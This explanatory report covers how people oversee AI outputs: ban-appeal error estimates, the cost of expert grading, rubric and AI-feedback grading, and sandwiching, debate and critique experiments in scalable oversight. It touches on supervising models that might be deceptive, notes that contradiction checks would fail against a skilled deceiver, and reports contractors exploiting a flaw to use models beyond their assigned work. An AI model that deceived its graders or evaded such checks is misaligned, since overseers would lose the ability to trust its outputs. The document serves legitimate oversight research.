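| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Appeals per 100 bans | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 3.3% | 10.6% |
| Overturned bans as a share of all bans | 0.12% | 0.37% |

Bans rose almost eightfold and the share of banned users who appealed barely changed, but appeals became three times as likely to succeed. Anthropic may have banned more people by mistake as it expanded enforcement. It may also have become more willing to reverse bans, or the mix of users who appealed may have changed. The totals don't show which of these happened.

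Neither 10.6% nor 0.37% is the share of bans that were wrong. Applying 10.6% to every ban would imply 1.2 million mistakes, but people who did nothing wrong have more reason to appeal than spammers who can open another account. The 0.37% has the opposite flaw, because it treats every ban that nobody appealed as correct. If Anthropic judged every appeal correctly and the appeals all concerned bans from the same period, then:

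Share of bans that were wrong = 0.37% ÷ share of wrongly banned users who appealed

The error rate would be 0.37% if all the wrongly banned users appealed, 0.74% if half did, and 3.7%, or about 420,000 accounts, if only a tenth did. These figures exclude harmful users whom Anthropic failed to ban.

Anthropic doesn't say who or what decided the appeals. Five minutes of human reading for each would have taken about 33,000 hours, or about 37 people working full-time for six months. A company of Anthropic's size could afford that, but software may well have handled many of the appeals. If so, a reversal is weaker evidence that a person looked at the case.

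Reviewers could estimate the error rate by examining 1,000 bans chosen at random, including ones that nobody appealed. At 20 minutes each, this would take about 333 hours, a hundredth of the time needed to read every appeal. If they judged 20 of the bans to be mistaken, the estimated error rate for all 11.4 million would be 2%, with a margin of error from about 1.3% to 3.1%.

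## Paying experts to label and grade AI outputs

AI companies pay doctors, lawyers, engineers and scientists to judge such things as whether a treatment plan is safe or a contract is enforceable. Nobody can learn to make these judgments in several weeks, which is how long Meta takes to train its reviewers of allegedly illegal content. The experts' work is slow and expensive, and they often disagree with each other.

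### From general contractors to professionals

The people who label data for AI companies, usually called annotators, compare answers, write example answers for a model to imitate, and write or apply rubrics. A rubric lists specific things that an answer should or shouldn't contain and assigns points to each.

OpenAI relied on comparisons and example answers when it trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes a team of about 40 contractors who ranked four to nine answers at a time. Each ranking compared every pair of answers, so it gave between 6 and 36 comparisons. Rankings for about 33,000 requests produced at least about 200,000 comparisons, though 36 comparisons from one ranking contain less information than 36 separate ones.

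These few people had a large effect. Raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's, even when the InstructGPT model was a hundred times smaller. The contractors had passed a screening test but needed no professional expertise, because most requests were for everyday help such as brainstorming or rewriting text. Even so, two contractors agreed on only about 73% of comparisons.

As models improved, companies began to use them for work that contractors without specialist training couldn't check. Such a contractor can tell that a story is dull but probably not that a tax calculation uses the wrong rule. Companies can hire someone who knows the rule or give a non-expert help from an AI. Sandwiching experiments test the second approach.

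### Anthropic's feedback workforce

General annotation still takes place on a large scale. The roughly 50,000 people on Anthropic's feedback platforms generated about 133 million exchanges between May 2025 and April 2026. That averages 2,660 per person, or about 55 a week, so most of them probably worked part-time or for a short period. If each exchange took two minutes, the work took 4.4 million hours, equal to about 2,300 people working full-time. At an assumed $30 an hour, that labor would have cost about $133 million.

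Hiring so many people quickly creates another oversight problem, because the company also needs time to check who they are. Outside vendors vetted the workers, and according to The Next Web, many of these vendors couldn't have screened out people seeking to build chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's filters against biological misuse were off on these platforms throughout. A later scan of the transcripts found no clearly concerning misuse. Separately, a few contractors exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable.

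### GDPval and the two-hour judgment

OpenAI has published the best public figures on the cost of expert grading. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on work from 44 occupations, such as legal memos, engineering designs and sales forecasts. The professionals who wrote the tasks needed at least four years' experience and had 14 on average. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. OpenAI selected fewer than a tenth of applicants.

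Before anyone graded an AI's work, experts reviewed each of the test's 1,320 tasks an average of five times, for a total of about 6,600 reviews. For the 220 tasks that OpenAI later published, experts in the relevant occupation compared AI work with a human professional's. They saw the request, any reference files and the unlabeled finished products. Each model attempted every task three times, and three experts graded each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model.

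An expert's first comparison on a task took 109 minutes on average. Patwardhan and colleagues valued that time at $86, using the median American wage for each occupation. The formula is simple:

Cost per judgment = minutes ÷ 60 × hourly pay

At this rate, grading one model takes about 3,600 hours and costs $170,000. The work would probably take fewer hours in practice, since an expert who already knows the files can grade a second attempt faster and rank several products in one sitting. But the pay estimate is probably too low because the experts were unusually experienced, and the total excludes recruitment, training and the vendor's margin.

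The cost depends heavily on the profession. These examples apply the 109-minute average to rounded median wages from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics for May 2024:

| Profession | Hourly wage | Cost of a 109-minute judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | At least $115 | At least $209 |
| Lawyer | $73 | $133 |
| Software developer | $64 | $116 |
| Registered nurse | $45 | $82 |
| Accountant | $39 | $71 |
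| Customer service representative | $21 | $38 |

Companies often have to pay more than the usual wage to attract professionals to temporary work. Mercor, which recruits experts for AI labs, said in October 2025 that its contractors earned over $85 an hour on average, and that it paid more than 30,000 of them a total of over $1.5 million a day. At $85 an hour, $1.5 million buys about 17,600 hours of work, an average of 35 minutes a day per contractor. The same sum would pay for about 9,700 judgments like those in GDPval. Labs seldom publish what they spend on experts, but at that rate, payments through Mercor alone come to about $550 million a year.

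### How much time is left after checking

Expert review also limits how much time AI can save. The GDPval tasks took professionals an average of 404 minutes to do themselves. Patwardhan and colleagues considered a professional who tries the AI once, checks the result, and redoes the task if the AI's version is worse than a human's:

Expected time = AI's time + review time + (1 − w) × time to do the task

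Here w is the share of tasks on which experts preferred the AI's work. GPT-5 was about 90 times faster than a person and had a w of 39%. The professional would spend about 4 minutes waiting, 109 minutes checking and an average of 246 minutes redoing rejected work. That adds up to roughly 360 minutes, so using GPT-5 would be only 1.12 times faster than working alone. With the older model GPT-4o, which had a w of 12.5%, using AI would have been slower than working alone.

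Better models need less correction, but their work still takes time to review. Even if GPT-5 had produced perfect work every time, the professional would have been only about 3.6 times faster. Saving more time would require checking faster or skipping some checks.

Skipping checks would be risky on current evidence. In a further exercise, experts classified about 3% of GPT-5's losing outputs as potentially catastrophic, for problems such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. Models have improved a lot since then, but GDPval gives them unusually complete instructions. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six newer models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee.

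### When experts disagree

GDPval's experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, about the same as InstructGPT's contractors. Patwardhan and colleagues scored a win for the AI as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and defined agreement between two experts as 1 minus the difference between their scores, so a win and a tie count as half an agreement. The experts' long experience apparently didn't make them agree more than the contractors did, probably because they were judging much harder work.

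A rough model helps to interpret the 71%. Suppose there are no ties, one product really is better, and each expert identifies it with probability p. If their mistakes are independent, two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong:

Agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If one product is always better and the experts make independent errors, 71% agreement implies that each expert is right about 82% of the time, and a majority of three about 92%. A majority of real experts is right less often than that if they share blind spots. Sometimes neither product is better, and the experts just have different preferences.

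The agreement rate was highest for weaker models, whose work is easier to tell from a professional's. Experts' judgments become less reliable as models approach their level, which is a problem for any plan that depends on expert grading. If agreement fell to 58%, each expert would be right only 70% of the time under the same assumptions, and matching the earlier three experts would take a majority vote of eleven.

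Blinding the graders was also difficult. OpenAI removed model names from the files, but its own models often used long dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. If experts recognized a model, their opinion of it could have affected their judgment.

### Writing a rubric once

When experts compare AI products, their judgments apply only to those products, so the experts have to start again whenever a new model appears. A rubric can be reused because the expert lists in advance what a good answer should contain, and a model then checks each new answer against that list.

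OpenAI used this approach in 2025 for HealthBench, a test of how well models answer health questions. For the test, 262 physicians helped write rubrics for 5,000 conversations, with 48,562 different criteria in total (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025). A typical criterion might award points for advising emergency care or subtract points for inventing a dosage. GPT-4.1 judged which criteria each answer met, and the answer's score was its total points divided by the highest possible total.

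If each conversation took half an hour of a physician's time, writing the rubrics would have taken 2,500 hours. That is less than the 3,600 hours it takes to grade a single model on GDPval, and OpenAI can reuse the rubrics for any number of models.

A rubric can only catch what its writer anticipated. Suppose a physician writes one that awards 5 points for advising urgent care, 3 for asking about other medicines and 2 for clear language, and subtracts 6 for a dangerous dose. An answer that does all four scores 4 out of 10. If the physician hadn't thought to include the dosage penalty, the same answer would get a perfect score. Training models on rubrics makes this worse, because it rewards only what earns points. To find such omissions, experts need to read some high-scoring answers in full, without the rubric.

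Someone also has to verify that the grading model applies the criteria correctly. A common measure is macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for the two possible decisions, "met" and "not met". Each F1 score combines precision and recall. If 90% of criteria are met, a grader that always answers "met" will agree with the physicians 90% of the time but have a macro F1 of only 0.47.

GPT-4.1 scored about 0.71 on criteria that physicians had also judged. This was better than the average physician in five of seven subject areas, which partly reflects how often the physicians disagreed with each other.

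*ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical test for AI models, had two separate groups of physicians apply the same rubrics. One group had 90 doctors, most of them residents, who are still in training, and the other had 45 doctors, all attending physicians or more senior. The comparison covered 2,750 answers from 11 models that both groups had graded, with 82,500 decisions per group. Grading one more model on the test's 250 cases would take up to 7,500 decisions, or about 42 hours at 20 seconds each. The test also has an automated grader, whose macro F1 against the physicians' decisions was between 0.81 and 0.84.

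An average like this can hide a lot of uncertainty. Macro F1 was below 0.6 in only about 6% of cases for the three models on which the physicians agreed most, but in more than 28% for Claude Opus 4.6 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. An automated grader could therefore match the physicians well overall even if the correct label were in doubt for over a quarter of one model's cases.

### AI feedback from written principles

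Companies can also have a model compare answers in place of people. Anthropic introduced a well-known version of this in *Constitutional AI* (Bai et al., 2022). People wrote a short list of principles, such as preferring the less harmful answer. A model criticized and rewrote its own answers to follow these principles, and the researchers trained it on the rewritten answers. A model then chose which of two answers better fit a principle, and these choices replaced human labels for harmfulness. People still compared answers for helpfulness.

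Having a model label outputs from written instructions uses human attention efficiently, since one carefully written sentence can influence millions of labels. But a mistake in the sentence, or in how the model applies it, affects all of them too. If forty contractors misunderstand an instruction in different ways, their labels will disagree, and someone may notice. A single model will usually misapply it consistently, so its labels can look more trustworthy than the contractors' even though they are wrong. Rerunning the model or adding more copies of it won't reveal the error.

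A model used as a grader may also approve outputs that have the same faults as its own. GDPval offers some evidence of this. OpenAI's automated grader, built on GPT-5, agreed less with experts when it judged the more capable OpenAI models, which is consistent with earlier findings that models often favour their own answers. Companies can reduce the risk by using a different developer's model as the judge, but models trained on similar data may still share many blind spots.

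AI feedback has not made human feedback obsolete, even at Anthropic. The company's 50,000-person human feedback workforce was still active more than two years after it published its AI feedback method.

### Checking an automated grader against experts

Experts can also judge a small sample and leave the rest to an automated grader. OpenAI's GDPval grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. This gap is larger than it sounds, because two graders who guessed and never gave ties would agree about 50% of the time. Under the same simple model as before, the automated grader would be right about 74% of the time and an expert about 82%. Patwardhan and colleagues don't consider the grader a full substitute for experts.

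GDPval excluded 12 of its 220 tasks from automated grading because the grader couldn't handle them reliably. The grader had no internet access, struggled with sounds other than speech, and could run code only in Python. If a company reports an automated score without mentioning such exclusions, readers may assume the score also covers the work the grader couldn't judge.

Bias is more worrying than random error. Random mistakes in both directions tend to cancel out when a grader judges thousands of answers, while a consistent preference for one model or style remains. A company can estimate the bias by having experts judge a random sample that the automated grader has also judged:

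Corrected score = grader's average on everything + (experts' average − grader's average on the shared sample)

Suppose an automated grader finds that a model wins 50% of comparisons. On the sample that experts also graded, the grader's win rate for the model is 52% and the experts' is 45%. Subtracting this 7-point gap gives a corrected overall win rate of 43%. Experts can thus correct the overall average by judging only a fraction of the comparisons. However, the correction doesn't identify which individual grades are wrong, and it may no longer apply when the company tests a new model.

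A small sample can also miss a bias. With 200 expert judgments, an agreement rate of 66% has a margin of error of nearly 7 percentage points. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take about 2,150 judgments, or $185,000 at $86 each. The grader may behave differently with each model or profession, so one overall sample is not enough to validate it for all of them.

### Can AI judge safety research?

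These methods would save the most expert time on work where no test can show which answer is right. AI safety research involves a lot of this work, and companies hope to automate some of it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured whether models can predict which research proposals experienced safety researchers prefer. On 92 pairs of proposals, the best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers.

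Baig and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. They recruited ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience, and assigned four to each question. The researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. For every five questions, a researcher had 90 minutes to work alone and 60 minutes for discussion. Labeling therefore took about 90 hours of expert time, or almost an hour for each of the 92 pairs in the final test.

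At first, the researchers agreed with one another's preferences 53% of the time, little better than a coin flip. Discussion alone didn't raise overall agreement, which was 49% afterward between researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion. Among judgments made with strong confidence, agreement rose from 59% to 68%. The second figure comes from only 65 comparisons, so the increase could easily be chance, but discussion may have helped researchers recognize when they had good reasons for their view. Confidence was almost useless among the programmers in the silent-defect experiment, who worked without a colleague to challenge them.

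To build the test, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs where a researcher felt strongly confident after discussion and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They also limited how often each proposal could appear, because one would otherwise have been in 40 of 166 pairs. Agreement on the remaining pairs was 77%. This filtering makes the test cleaner but removes the close calls, which a research manager also has to decide. One safety researcher would therefore predict another's opinion of an ordinary pair less than 77% of the time.

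Transcripts of the discussions help to explain the disagreements:

| Cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about how techniques or future AI would behave | 23% |
| Different weight on importance, novelty or feasibility | 21% |
| One researcher had misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far a proposal should answer the question | 5% |
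| Other | 19% |

More time and clearer writing might have prevented many of these, especially the misreadings. But the two largest causes, which account for 44%, are real differences of opinion. Paying for more hours wouldn't necessarily resolve them, and averaging the scores would hide them.

The models' results are hard to interpret with so few pairs. If all 19 models tested had been guessing independently, at least one would have had nearly an even chance of reaching 60%. Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason, and it improved similarly when it scored proposals one at a time. That is some evidence of real ability, but the other models didn't improve consistently.

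Models also made mistakes that a person checking only the average score would miss. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, models did 17 points better on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. Giving models examples of the researchers' past judgments sometimes raised their scores, but they often used the examples to infer which techniques particular researchers liked. A grader that learns its experts' tastes can agree with them more without getting better at judging research.

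Readers of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong questioned whether the comparison was fair. The researchers had discussed the proposals with each other, while each model worked alone and couldn't search the web. One reader also calculated that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, which may be too little to form a considered opinion. In reply, one of the paper's authors accepted that it might be fairer to say models did worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion.

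The forum version of *TASTE* suggests that future models could close the gap. Fable 5 matched 69% of the labels on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it matched only about four of the other 18. If it had done equally well on those 18, it would have scored 69% overall, still below the researchers' 77%.

In the forum discussion, one researcher expected models to become much better at choosing research that produces a clear score, because tests of that skill are easier to build. The researcher was unsure how far the skill would carry over to questions that don't produce a clear score. When a quick experiment can settle a question, a lab could let models choose what to try and use the results to correct them. Its experts would then have more time for proposals whose value may not become clear for years. Until then, the only check on an expert's judgment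 of such a proposal is another expert, who may well disagree.

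## Sandwiching experiments and assisted human judges

A company that can't find enough experts could give non-experts an AI assistant instead. Sandwiching experiments test whether non-experts with such an assistant can judge as well as experts.

### Cotra's proposal

Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching in 2021. The name refers to the model's ability at a task, which falls between that of non-experts and experts. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) describe the procedure in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model using the supervision method the researchers want to test. They may not ask the experts for help or read anything the experts have written. Once the non-experts are satisfied with the result, the experts score it, and the researchers revise the method and try again.

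Cotra's example was medical advice. A language model has absorbed more medical research than any doctor, along with much outdated and mistaken writing about medicine. The non-experts would have to get only good advice from it without consulting a doctor or a textbook. They might ask the same question in many ways and accept only answers that stayed consistent.

If such a method worked, experts would only need to check a sample of the judgments instead of making all of them. Suppose a company needs 10,000 judgments that each take an expert an hour. Assisted non-experts could make all 10,000, and experts would score perhaps 500 to confirm that the method still worked, which would cut expert time from 10,000 hours to 500. The non-experts' hours would still grow with the number of judgments, and experts would have to score a new sample whenever the model or the type of work changed.

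### The first test

Bowman and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, ran the first experiment of this kind. They hired ten people through a data-labelling company that paid at least $20 an hour. Five answered questions from MMLU, a set of exam questions that often require specialist knowledge. The other five answered questions from QuALITY, a reading test about stories of around 5,000 words. These stories usually take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had only five minutes per question. Each person answered 100 four-choice questions with a chat assistant and another 100 without it.

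| Accuracy | Exam questions | Timed reading questions |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Combined vote of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model did better than either the people or the model alone. They worked out sensible tactics, such as asking the model for a quotation from the story and then checking it. On exam questions, some turned each answer option into a separate true-or-false question and restarted the conversation between questions, which exposed inconsistencies in the model's answers. Participants also learned to trust the model's facts more than its arithmetic.

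The combined vote on the reading test looks less impressive given the total time it took. Four people spent five minutes each on a question, and those 20 minutes are about as long as one person would need to read the whole story. The vote still fell more than seven points short of the estimate for people who had read without a time limit.

Some features of the experiment also made supervision easier than usual. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn when to trust the model. Their accuracy improved by only 0.7% between the first and second halves, though, so this probably mattered little. Bowman and colleagues also excluded one person from each group who scored above 80% without help. This was reasonable because sandwiching requires non-experts who know less than the model, but it makes the assistant look more useful than it might be to a typical group.

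The participants could also be very confident and wrong. When their combined vote reached 99% confidence, the maximum, it was correct on 81% of exam questions and 88% of reading questions. Bowman and colleagues concluded that the method wasn't good enough for high-stakes use. They presented the experiment as evidence that researchers could study the problem with 2022 models, which were far weaker than today's.

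### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the conversations from this experiment and found that longer questioning was associated with worse answers. On the exam questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8.

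This suggested a simple explanation for the high scores. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. The message counts don't prove it, because people naturally ask more about questions they find hard. But a rough calculation shows how much the strategy could achieve. Let k be the share of questions a person knows, and m the model's accuracy. If the person guesses among four answers when working alone, then:

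Accuracy alone = k + (1 − k) × 25%

Accuracy when deferring = k + (1 − k) × m

The unaided score of 57.2% on exam questions implies that people knew roughly 43% of the answers. Deferring to a model with 57.2% accuracy on the rest would give about 76%, almost exactly what the assisted participants scored. This estimate is optimistic, since it assumes that people can tell which answers they know and that the model does equally well on the questions they don't. Even so, the participants may have needed little skill at cross-examining the model.

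On the reading test, the same calculation gives 72%, nearly five points below the actual score. Recchia and colleagues also found no relationship between the number of messages and accuracy on this test. The participants could check what the model told them against the story, so some of their improvement probably came from doing so.

Deferring to the model when unsure is a good way to score well on a test, but it provides less supervision as models improve. Suppose a model gets 25 of 100 questions wrong, and a person knows the answers to ten of those. Correcting them raises the score from 75 to 85. A better model gets only 15 wrong, all on subjects the person knows nothing about. The final score is again 85, but the share of errors the person catches has fallen from 40% to zero. Anyone who looked only at the score would think that oversight was working as well as before.

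### Two experiments with harder questions

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments in which participants would seldom know the answer. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, and each had two possible answers. The model was right on exactly three quarters of them. Participants knew it was usually but not always right.

In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions, then chatted with the model and answered again. They spent a median of seven minutes per question. Half of them also read model-written arguments for both answers before the chat. Accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but participants would have scored 75% by accepting every answer the model gave. Those who read the arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, a difference too small to rule out chance.

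The overall score doesn't distinguish missed errors from false objections. The model's initial answer was wrong on 192 of the questions, and participants got 72 of those right (38%). To reach 71% overall, they must have got about 82% of the other questions right, so they rejected roughly 18% of the model's correct answers. These false objections outnumbered the errors they caught because the model was right three times as often as it was wrong.

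Even the 38% overstates how well people probed the model. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model gave the right answer during the chat after giving the wrong one beforehand. Participants drew out contradictions or pieced together the answer in 40 cases, about a fifth of the questions the model had got wrong. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would be much less useful against a model that was consistently wrong or skilled at deception.

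Showing people both arguments helped when the model was wrong. It also made them less likely to follow the model in general, which may be why the overall gain was small. The result is worth pursuing because the purpose of oversight is to catch the model's errors, but Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison in advance.

The second experiment gave people much more time and better resources. The researchers recruited 106 freelancers who had done well on a short version of the task, and paid them $17.50 for each of 48 questions. Participants read an answer from GPT-4, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received a list of AI-written questions to investigate.

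| Group | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 75% |
| People with GPT-4's answer | 74% |
| People with GPT-4's answer and suggested questions | 73% |
| Ten people with neither | 73% |

The 5,088 judgments took about 1,700 hours, at 20 minutes each, and cost about $89,000 in basic pay. They were no more accurate than the GPT-4 answers available before the research began. Online research made people more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A participant who found support for one claim in an answer may have taken it as support for the answer's conclusion. The effect persisted in a later group that earned an extra $15 for every correct answer.

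The scores of the ten people who worked without AI varied much more than the others' did. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 who saw GPT-4's answers, and another two scored 58% and 50%. Seeing the same answers may have moved the 106 people's scores toward GPT-4's, helping weak researchers and holding back strong ones. Ten people are too few to establish this, but a company that wants its best reviewers to catch errors could ask them to reach their own answer before they see the model's.

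Recchia and colleagues list several reasons not to generalise from these null results. They tested only simple forms of help on questions with two possible answers, and some participants may not have tried very hard. In the first experiment, seven minutes may have been too short, and participants had no outside sources. In the second, experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction, so better assistance might have worked.

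### Debates before a human judge

Debate is a stronger form of help because each debater has a reason to point out the other's mistakes. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues tested it in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), using questions about short stories that the judge couldn't read. Two debaters had the full text and argued for different answers, quoting short passages as evidence. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge heard from a single adviser assigned to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

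With skilled human debaters, judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% after consultancy. Debates averaged 2.7 rounds, compared with 4 for consultancy. At 250 words a minute, a typical session of about 1,000 words takes around four minutes to read, while the whole story takes about 20. The judge also had to write questions and comments, so the actual time saved was smaller than this difference.

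The researchers gave judges an incentive to save time by scoring them as follows:

Score = log₂(p) − 0.05 × t

Here p is the judge's final probability for the correct answer, and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who said 50% and stopped immediately would score −1. Judges of human debates averaged slightly better, at −0.89. After consultancy with a human adviser, judges averaged −1.24, even though they picked the right answer 74% of the time. Confident mistakes explain much of this result, because a judge who gives the correct answer a probability of only 5% scores −4.3. A company that acts on its reviewers' stated confidence should care about confident mistakes as well as overall accuracy.

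Inattention was a common cause of wrong decisions. Of only about 25 mistaken debate judgments, 38% involved a judge missing a clear argument from the honest debater, and 25% involved a judge stopping after one round, before either side could answer the other. The honest debater was also at fault in 46% of the mistakes, for failing to use important evidence.

When GPT-4 argued, debate had no advantage over consultancy. Accuracy was 78% with debate and 80% with consultancy. GPT-4 was bad at finding evidence and at defending false answers, so a lone AI adviser misled fewer people than a human one. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) got better results from AI debaters. Human judges answered 60% of questions correctly without help and 88% after a debate, according to the survey *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language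 Statistics* (2024). Letting judges comment between rounds made little difference, so they could save time by reading only the finished debate.

Khan and colleagues also found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, while more persuasive lone advisers made them less accurate. This suggests that debate could improve as models do. But the judges' main disadvantage in these studies was that they hadn't read a text the debaters had. A real reviewer may have all the documents and still be unable to follow the reasoning, and quotations won't solve that problem.

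In a later study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people who already held mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 and had them judge specific factual claims. In a study by Carro and colleagues, published in October 2026, judges chose between statements about unfamiliar scientific and technical subjects.

| Study | Consultancy, before → after | Debate, before → after |
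|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | About 50% → 74% | About 50% → 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, AI debaters | About 50% → 80% | About 50% → 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |

Debate protected correct beliefs better than consultancy. When judges in Rahman and colleagues' study began with the right answer and a lone consultant argued against it, about half changed their minds. Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 23% of consultancy sessions, compared with 9% of debates.

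Each session in that study took about 11 minutes. Dividing this by the gain in accuracy gives the human time for each additional correct answer:

11 minutes ÷ 0.069 ≈ 160 minutes

Spending almost three hours to get one more correct answer may be worthwhile for a decision about public health, but it would be far too long for routine work. The debates in Carro and colleagues' study were much shorter. Reading a 600-word debate takes about two and a half minutes, which works out to 15 minutes of reading per additional correct answer.

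The gain that Carro and colleagues found is harder to interpret because their judges began below 50%. If the debates had just confused everyone into guessing, accuracy would still have risen from 41% to about 50%. The basic debate appears to have had only 92 judges, judging from the percentages, so their 57.6% accuracy isn't clearly better than guessing. Adding judges from the group experiments raises accuracy to 61.3%, which is clearly better than guessing.

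Consultancy is also an unusually weak alternative in both studies, because the adviser is wrong half the time by design. In practice, a model chooses which answer to defend and is usually right more than half the time. As of 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges using an oversight method did better than human judges who only heard a modern frontier model argue for the answer it preferred. Carro and colleagues' results suggest that this would be hard to achieve. Before reading any debate, Claude Sonnet 4 answered 85% of their questions correctly and Gemini 3 Flash 93%, far more than the human judges did after reading the debates.

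Debate still has a purpose because it is meant for supervising a model that might be deceptive, and accepting the model's answer offers no protection against that. But on questions where the model is honest and well informed, debate is currently slower and less accurate than accepting its answer.

Theorists are still looking for debate protocols that require fewer human judgments. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) study problems that debaters can break into pieces without making the final answer too sensitive to small errors in those pieces. They prove that no other protocol that treats human judgment as a black box can do better than theirs on these problems.

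### More judges, or more selective ones

A company might use several judges if one is unreliable. Carro and colleagues report that majority voting raised accuracy from 43.1% to 62.5%, and that giving confident judges more weight raised it from 45.8% to 65.3%. These are the largest gains in their study, partly because the groups started so low. Individual judges in the combined data reached 61.3%. Compared with that figure, majority voting added only about one point and confidence weighting added four, and both methods require several times as many judges.

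Discussion did not improve accuracy when groups of two to four people, with a coordinator, talked for 3 to 10 minutes after reading a debate. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. A company that wants several opinions would do better to collect them separately.

Confidence was more informative here than it was for the programmers who missed silent defects. Judges who reported confidence of at least 85 out of 100 after a debate were right 75% of the time. But only 28% of judges were that confident, so getting one such judgment took between three and four attempts on average. The other judgments would have to go to someone else.

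AI judges could take over some of this work, though the evidence is mixed. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate helped GPT-5.2 but not most other models, and larger panels were no more accurate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied weak AI judges that score a stronger model's answers for training. Carro and colleagues report that, in that study, debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling good answers from bad.

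### Critiques and evidence

A model can also help by writing a critique that points out possible flaws in an answer, so the reviewer can check a specific objection instead of searching the whole answer. William Saunders and colleagues developed this approach in 2022, and McAleese and colleagues followed in 2024 with CriticGPT, a model that critiques other models' work. According to *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), CriticGPT did better than individual people, but a person working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

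False objections in a critique matter as much as missed flaws, because each one takes time to check and may lead the reviewer to reject good work. People who rely on the same critique will also tend to miss the same flaws, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a research paper from the same AI-written critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings of one paper prove very little.

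Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, compared ten kinds of assistance on a simpler task, deciding whether a sentence written by the company's Gemini models was accurate. An AI fact-checker could show reviewers its search results, selected evidence, explanation, verdict or confidence. Reviewers relied too heavily on the fact-checker when they saw its explanation, verdict and confidence. They did better with only the search results and evidence, which helped when the fact-checker was right and did no harm when it was wrong.

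This fits a warning in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also from Google DeepMind, that people who are "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation may always defer. A verdict saves a reviewer more time than a set of quotations does, but only by replacing the reviewer's own judgment, which is what the company is paying for.

### Sending people only the doubtful cases

Of all these experiments, Jain and colleagues' used people most efficiently, by giving them fewer cases. They ran their fact-checker 50 times on each of 1,918 sentences and measured its confidence by how much the runs agreed. They accepted its verdict when agreement was above 62% and used human ratings for the other 280 sentences. On those, the human majority vote was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the fact-checker.

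Human raters completed about 25 sentences an hour, and each sentence had 5.5 ratings on average. This gives a rough estimate of the human time involved:

| Who judged | Accuracy | Human hours |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% | 0 |
| People alone, by majority vote | 80.6% | 419 |
| AI, with people judging the 280 doubtful sentences | 89.3% | 61 |
| The same, with people shown evidence | 91.3% | 61, at the same pace |

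Having people judge every sentence took the most time and gave the worst results. Having them judge only the doubtful sentences cut their work by 85% and led to about 31 more correct judgments than the AI made alone, at roughly two hours of human time per additional correct judgment. Showing people evidence raised the gain to about 69, or less than an hour each if they worked at the same pace.

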